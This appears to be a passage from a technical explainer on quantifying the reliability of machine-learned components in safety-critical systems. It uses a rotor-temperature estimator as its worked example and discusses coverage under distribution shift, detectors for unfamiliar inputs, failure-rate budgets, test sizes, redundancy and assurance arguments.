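The method guarantees at least 97.5% average coverage in the new country if the density ratio is correct and the relation between inputs and temperature has not changed. The ratio is rarely known, but engineers can estimate it with a classifier that distinguishes validation data from data from use. If both groups are the same size and the classifier gives an 80% probability that an input comes from use, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Any error in the estimate affects the coverage. As with weighted validation results, the validation data must also contain the new conditions.

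Where engineers can name the conditions, calibrating separately for each one is often better. If coverage is at least 97.5% in hot weather and at least 97.5% otherwise, it is at least 97.5% for any mixture of the two, so engineers don't need to know the new proportions. But this requires hot drives in the new country to resemble those used for calibration, and they may not if its hot days are hotter.

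### Adaptive updating

A new coolant changes the relation between inputs and temperature, so weighting the old errors doesn't help. Adaptive methods instead adjust the bound after each new true value. A simple version for the rotor widens the upper bound by 0.39 °C after a miss and narrows it by 0.01 °C after a success. The changes cancel out at one miss per 39 successes, which is a miss rate of 2.5%. After T drives,

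miss rate = 2.5% + (final Q − initial Q) / (0.4 × T)

This is arithmetic and requires no assumption about the distribution. Q can't rise or fall indefinitely, because a very wide bound produces no misses and so keeps narrowing, while a very tight one keeps widening. If Q changes by no more than 30 °C over 10,000 drives, the miss rate for those drives will be within 0.75 percentage points of 2.5%.

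The guarantee applies only to long-run average coverage, so misses could be frequent every summer and absent every winter. The method also widens the bound only after a miss. If a new coolant makes all underestimates 8 °C larger, the bound widens by that much only after about 21 misses.

The greater obstacle is that it needs the true value after each drive, which cars in use can't supply. A manufacturer could run a few instrumented cars and send the updated bound to all the others. The guarantee would then apply to the instrumented cars, and extending it to the rest would require evidence that they age the same way and drive in similar conditions.

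### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If true values are unavailable, the component can at least check whether its inputs resemble the data on which engineers validated it. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean on a camera system that looks for other aircraft, explains that a network's own predicted uncertainty can't replace this check, because it is meaningful only for inputs from the distribution used in development. A rotor network that has learned to output a standard deviation of 2 °C in steady running could output the same value for coolant far hotter than any in its data.

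Even for familiar inputs, Cima and colleagues want engineers to test the uncertainty experimentally. About 30% of the answers a classifier gives with 70% confidence should be wrong, but modern networks often fail this check. The mathematical arguments for learned percentiles assume perfect training, which is rare in practice. They also warn that good averages can hide weak regions, and that errors in these regions tend to come in runs, so smoothing successive estimates would do little to remove them.

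Their hazard analysis shows why detection matters. They class wrong guidance as a minor failure if the system warns pilots that it has failed, and as a hazardous one if it gives no warning while another aircraft is a threat.

The simplest detector compares each input with fixed limits, such as a coolant temperature between −20 and 65 °C. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign reader to explain why this is not enough. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain but barely present in the training data, and the network may also fail to learn a sign that the data do contain. Checking domain limits would reveal only the Chinese sign.

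More sensitive detectors measure how far the current inputs are from the training data. In *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE measured this distance for batches of 50 images. It converted the distance into a score using a curve fitted to deliberately blurred and fogged images. A score near 0 means the batch is similar to the training data.

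| Task | Familiar batches | Unfamiliar batches |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs; house numbers as the unfamiliar data | 0 to 0.11 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Finding people; a different set of street scenes as the unfamiliar data | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.43 to 0.47 |

A cut-off of 0.3 would have sorted all 40 batches correctly. But only 20 of them were unfamiliar, so missing none shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detector misses fewer than 14% of such batches. Even this assumes that the batches are independent and that the cut-off was fixed beforehand. House numbers are also easy for a traffic-sign detector to recognise as unfamiliar. The score was much lower for the street scenes, which are closer to the original data, and readings from a slowly drifting current sensor could be even closer to that sensor's original data.

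Batches also take time to collect. At two readings a second, 50 readings take 25 seconds, during which the rotor can heat up by 5 °C, half the error margin.

Cima and colleagues ask engineers to quantify the probability that unfamiliar data go undetected. This is harder than measuring a miss rate, because engineers can't randomly sample everything that might be unfamiliar. A measured detection rate applies only to the kinds of change tested, such as a sensor reading 3% low or coolant at 75 °C, so engineers should report a separate rate for each.

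They also treat the detector as a safety function that needs the same statistical analysis as the network, and object to designs that rely on a monitor to compensate for an unreliable network. The monitor may have to be as complex as the network, and the fallback may be dangerous, since stopping on a motorway or a runway is not always safe. For the rotor, reducing the torque gradually is a reasonable response to an alarm. A new coolant that leaves the inputs unchanged would trigger no alarm, so the manufacturer would still have to bench-test motors with the new coolant, and some aged ones.

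## From interval coverage to a safety claim

If the rotor network makes ten estimates a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. With a miss rate of 2.5%, the true temperature lies outside the interval for 900 of them. Safety targets are orders of magnitude lower. In aviation, a failure with minor consequences, such as slightly more work for the crew, may occur at most 0.001 times per flight hour (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). *Bounding the Black Box* uses one in a billion per operating hour as the limit for automatic emergency braking, and divides it among the ways the system can fail according to how often each situation arises.

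The 900 misses don't necessarily violate such targets, because very few misses lead to harm.

### The chain from a miss to a damaged motor

Several things have to happen on the same drive before a miss damages the invented motor. The probability of damage is the product of their probabilities, each calculated on the condition that everything before it has already happened:

P(damage) = P(demand) × P(miss | demand) × P(too low | demand and miss) × …

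A demand is a drive on which the rotor would overheat if the power stayed on. With invented figures, the whole chain is:

| Condition | Probability, given all the conditions above it |
|---|---|
| The rotor would overheat if the power stayed on | 0.001 per drive |
| The true temperature is outside its interval when the rotor reaches 160 °C | 0.025 |
| The estimate is too low, not too high | 0.5 |
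| The underestimate exceeds the 10 °C error margin | 0.5 |
| The error lasts long enough to damage the magnets | 0.8 |
| A separate temperature sensor in the stator doesn't cut the power either | 0.1 |

The second 0.5 comes from the earlier normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The two-sided interval ends at 9.0 °C, and about half of the errors above 9.0 °C are also above 10 °C. If the interval were wider than the margin, an error could exceed the margin without being a miss, and the chain would have to start from the error instead of the miss.

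The product is 0.0000005, or one damaged motor in two million drives. If a drive takes half an hour, the rate is one per million hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars making two drives a day would have one damaged motor about every ten days.

This result holds only if the conditions in the table are met. Suppose the engineers took the 0.025 from all drives, but most demands occur on long hill climbs. In the earlier example, the intervals contained the true temperature in only 60% of climbs, so the second factor is 0.4 instead of 0.025, and damage is 16 times as frequent as calculated.

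The stator sensor may have a similar problem. It might miss 10% of overheating rotors overall, but a worn cooling channel in the rotor could make the network's estimate too low while the stator stays cool. If the sensor fails on 60% of the drives where the network fails, the fleet loses almost ten motors a day instead of one every ten days. Both original figures may have been correct as averages over all drives.

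Independence is an even worse assumption for successive readings, because the rotor's temperature and the network's inputs change slowly. An error of 11 °C will probably still be there five seconds later, so the table has 0.8 for this step. About 0.6% of single readings are more than 10 °C too low. If readings were independent, the chance of 50 such errors in a row, or five seconds of them, would be 0.006 to the power of 50, which is practically zero. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) likewise notes that filters can remove scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones.

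### From a target for the aircraft to a requirement on the network

Pai, at NASA's Ames Research Center, works in the opposite direction, from the safety target down to the network. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A network looks for the sign in each camera image, and a simple rule then decides from twelve successive images whether to confirm a sign. The derivation has five steps:

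1. A missing alert is a minor failure, so the limit is 0.001 per flight hour.
2. A fault tree from an earlier study allocates 0.0004 per flight to missed signs.
3. An average flight passes two such signs, so the limit for each is 0.0002.
4. The component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the twelve images. It therefore fails if the network misses seven or more.
5. If p is the probability of missing the sign in one image, p has to satisfy

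Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ < 0.0002, summed from i = 7 to 12

The limit on p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a sum of 0.00005, a quarter of what the target allows.

The figure of twelve images comes from the aircraft's stopping distance. At 30 knots, with three seconds for the pilot to react and braking at 6 m/s², the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves 1.2 seconds before the aircraft is too close to stop at the sign, or twelve images at ten a second.

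The network can therefore miss one image in ten although the component may miss only one sign in 5,000. This works only if the misses are independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not. The justification is that engineers use the assumption only to set the requirement, and then have to test the component on real image sequences against both the per-sign and the per-image limits.

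As with the stop signs earlier, the per-sign test is the important one. Suppose a network misses every image of 1% of the signs and 9% of the images of the others. It misses 9.9% of images overall, which meets the requirement, but the component fails on at least 1% of signs, 50 times the limit.

For the limit per image, Pai calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent images. To show the limit per sign with 95% confidence, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign, all without a failure and each with its own twelve images.

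Pai also assumes that the camera works, that the images arrive undamaged and in order, and that nothing else at the airport looks like the sign. The derivation leaves out false detections, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

Pai leaves regression to future work, but the same approach works for the rotor. Suppose the hazard analysis allows one damaged motor in ten million hours, or 0.00000005 per half-hour drive. Dividing by 0.001 for the demand and 0.1 for the stator sensor gives 0.0005. The network must therefore make a lasting underestimate of more than 10 °C on no more than one overheating drive in 2,000. The rotor specification allows such errors in 2.5% of runs, 50 times as many.

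### Allowing for wrong labels and use outside the intended scope

A test result describes the component in its intended conditions, judged against correct labels. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, add terms for the cases in which one of these is wrong. In their example, a component may miss a stop sign without warning with a probability of at most 0.002, and they want 99.99% confidence in the test statistics. If t is the upper limit on the miss rate from the test, and s is the share of uses outside the intended scope, then

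P(miss without warning) ≤ t × (1 − s) + s

This assumes that the component misses every sign outside its scope, for example after the car has crossed a border. For label errors, they assume that every wrong label hides a real miss, so the share of wrong labels adds to t. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, the allowances have a large effect:

| Allowance | Miss rate the test has to rule out | Misses allowed |
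|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | fewer than 149 |
| 0.05% of uses are outside the scope | 0.15% | about 106 |
| 0.1% of labels are wrong | 0.1% | fewer than 64 |
| Both | 0.05% | about 25 |

The counts in the first and third rows come from Kläs and colleagues, and the other two come from the binomial formula. One wrong label in 1,000 would be excellent for most labelling teams, but it would use up half of the permitted miss rate.

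Warnings during operation can partly relax the limit on the miss rate. If a monitor detects 85 of 200 misses, Kläs and colleagues credit it with detecting 30%, the lower confidence limit. With the allowance for use outside the scope, the permitted miss rate then rises from 0.15% to 0.21%. But a good component produces few misses on which to test the monitor. If the monitor detected 11 of 25, the credit would drop to about one in eight.

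The 99.99% confidence applies only to the test statistics. The share of uses outside the scope is partly an expert's estimate, because usage data alone usually can't supply it. If the real share were 0.2% instead of 0.05%, it would use up the whole target, and even a perfect test result would not be enough. Kläs and colleagues say such estimates need to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence, which is hard to check at 99.99%.

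The same allowance requires fewer extra runs for the rotor. If 0.5% of drives are outside the operating domain, the test has to show a miss rate of at most about 2% instead of 2.5%, which takes 148 runs without a miss instead of 119.

### Can a learned model have a failure probability?

Both Pai and Kläs et al. assign a failure probability to software, which most safety standards don't do. Hardware wears out at random, but software gives the same output whenever it has the same input and internal state. A fault is either in the program or it isn't. As Pai explains, the aviation software standard, DO-178C, deliberately avoids failure probabilities. It instead requires a more rigorous development process where a failure would have worse consequences.

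In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020), of Siemens Mobility and TÜV Rheinland, propose counting a learned model's errors as random failures and giving them part of the budget for dangerous random failures. They argue that training a network is a kind of curve fitting in which the parameters depend on a random sample of data, so the model will make some errors even if every line of code is correct.

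Their example uses the lowest of the four safety integrity levels (SIL 1) in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. At this level, a protective function may fail in at most 10% of demands. They allot half of this (5%) to hardware and half to the model. Half of the model's share (2.5%) is for wrong classifications, and the other half is for the chance that the confidence limits on the model's two fitted parameters are wrong. The 2.5% does come from a safety budget, although the even split is only an illustration. At SIL 4, where the limit is 0.01%, the same split would leave 0.0025% for wrong classifications.

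A trained network can have a failure probability even though it is as deterministic as any other program, because the randomness can be in the inputs. If the network underestimates the temperature after a particular hot restart, it will do so every time. Pai defines the failure probability as the total probability of all inputs for which the model gives a wrong answer. Kläs and colleagues use the same idea, and add that learned components are especially likely to contain remaining faults. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggests a comparison with hardware, whose failure probability can also depend on conditions such as temperature.

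This answers the objection, but the probability then depends on the operational profile as well as the model. If a delivery company makes five times as many hot restarts, the failure probability changes even with the same software. Because every car runs the same network, failures can also cluster in a way that failures from hardware wear usually don't. A heatwave could damage hundreds of motors in a week even if the yearly average met the target.

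Supporters of failure probabilities still want rigorous development. Braband and Schäbe require a detailed analysis of the model. Kläs and colleagues include a separate branch in their safety argument to show that the developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a middle position for software in general. He says that quantifying reliability helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that it is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

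Much of the disagreement depends on the size of the probability. A failure rate of around 1% is measurable, and ignoring it because the component is software would discard useful evidence. The defenders of rigorous process have the stronger case when the rate is one in a billion per hour, because nobody can measure a rate that low.

### Why tests can't show very low rates

For a low failure rate p, the earlier condition for runs without a miss, (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, takes about 3/p independent trials, because −ln 0.05 is 3.0. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive this rule and note that 99.99% confidence takes about 9.2/p. At 95% confidence, the numbers are:

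| Limit to be shown | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5% of runs | 119 runs |
| 1% of demands | 299 demands |
| One in a million per hour | 3 million hours (about 340 years) |
| One in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) |

A limit of 1% is realistic for some applications. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that the research project safe.trAIn considers this limit appropriate for the perception systems of driverless trains. They also cite research suggesting that human drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

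According to Braband and Schäbe, proof from use alone requires 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, amounts that are hard to accumulate in practice. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly testing whether automated driving is safer than human driving would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. At German wages, labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of the country's economic output in 2019.

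The problem is older than machine learning. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing conventional life-critical software to the required reliability would take an impractical amount of effort. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

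**Redundancy.** Two networks that fail independently would need far less testing. For a joint failure rate of one in a billion per hour, each network would only need a failure rate of about 0.00003 per hour, which takes about 117,000 failure-free hours per network to show. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) concludes that driverless freight trains could be safe enough with cameras alone if they combine at least three independent detection modules.

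Gottschalk and colleagues tested how independent the errors of image classifiers are. Even the networks that differed most in training data, architecture and starting values had a correlation of about 0.60 between their errors. For two networks with the same failure probability p and correlation ρ,

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.00003 and ρ = 0.6, both networks fail together in about 0.00002 of all hours, roughly 20,000 times the target. The networks sorted small images from academic data sets, so the figure of 0.60 may not apply to other tasks or to much rarer failures, but the engineers would have to show that it doesn't. Showing this directly would mean counting joint failures, which takes the same 3 billion hours as testing the pair. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Using different sensors helped more, but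 not enough to achieve the full saving in test data.

**Prior evidence.** Bayesian methods combine the test with what engineers already know. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a conservative version, which uses the prior distribution that gives the most pessimistic result while still fitting the engineers' partial knowledge. Suppose the rotor engineers are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, and want 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%. They need about 830 failure-free runs instead of 2,995. The saving depends entirely on that initial 90% confidence, which has to come from other evidence, such as results from a similar motor. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to tests in which one failure changes the chance of the next.

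New software versions are another obstacle. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the tested version. A manufacturer that retrains its network every three months can't use 3 million hours of evidence on the old network without an argument that the new one is no worse.

For systems that need a high safety level, Braband and Schäbe recommend a simple conventional device that checks all dangerous decisions and blocks them if necessary. The device, rather than the learned component, then has to meet the safety level. In the rotor example, a better stator sensor could partly fill this role, provided it also reacts to the faults that make the network's predictions wrong.

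### Interval results in an assurance argument

An assurance argument breaks the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) gives a structure for such arguments about learned components. The top claim includes a tolerance, such as locating objects to within 20 cm, and a limit on how often the component may exceed it. Five further claims support the top claim: the requirements are complete, the data are sufficient, the design is suitable, the measured performance is good enough, and the operator can deal with problems that appear in use.

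A coverage of 97.5% on validation data is evidence for the claim about performance. Its usefulness depends on the other claims, since even a precise miss rate is of little use if the requirement was wrong. Burton considers direct measurement of the failure rate one of four kinds of evidence and says it is typically insufficient alone. The others are investigations of the model's specific weaknesses, safeguards during operation, and measures taken during design.

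For the rotor, the engineers would have to argue at least these assumptions separately:

| Assumption | Possible evidence | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The motor tolerates an underestimate of 10 °C | Tests on magnets; measured shutdown times | Errors within the margin cause damage |
| The reference temperature is right to within 1 °C | Calibration, including during fast heating | The test overlooks some misses |
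| The runs are independent and resemble real drives | Sampling records; comparison with vehicle logs | The true miss rate in use may be higher |
| One drive in 1,000 would overheat the rotor | Vehicle logs from hot and mountainous regions | Damage rises in proportion |
| The stator sensor fails on only 10% of the drives on which the network fails | Bench tests of faults that could affect both | Damage is up to ten times as frequent |
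| Motors, coolant and sensors stay as they were in the test | Control of design changes; tests of aged motors | The measured coverage no longer applies |
| The cars run the version that the engineers tested | Software records | The results describe a different component |

Engineers can quantify some of these assumptions and include them in the calculation, as Kläs and colleagues do with label errors. For others, such as the assumption that the list of influencing factors is complete, any number would be a guess. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* recommends restricting the conditions of use where such doubts remain, and relaxing the restrictions as evidence from operation accumulates. For example, the motor's manufacturer could limit torque on long climbs until it has tested enough of them.
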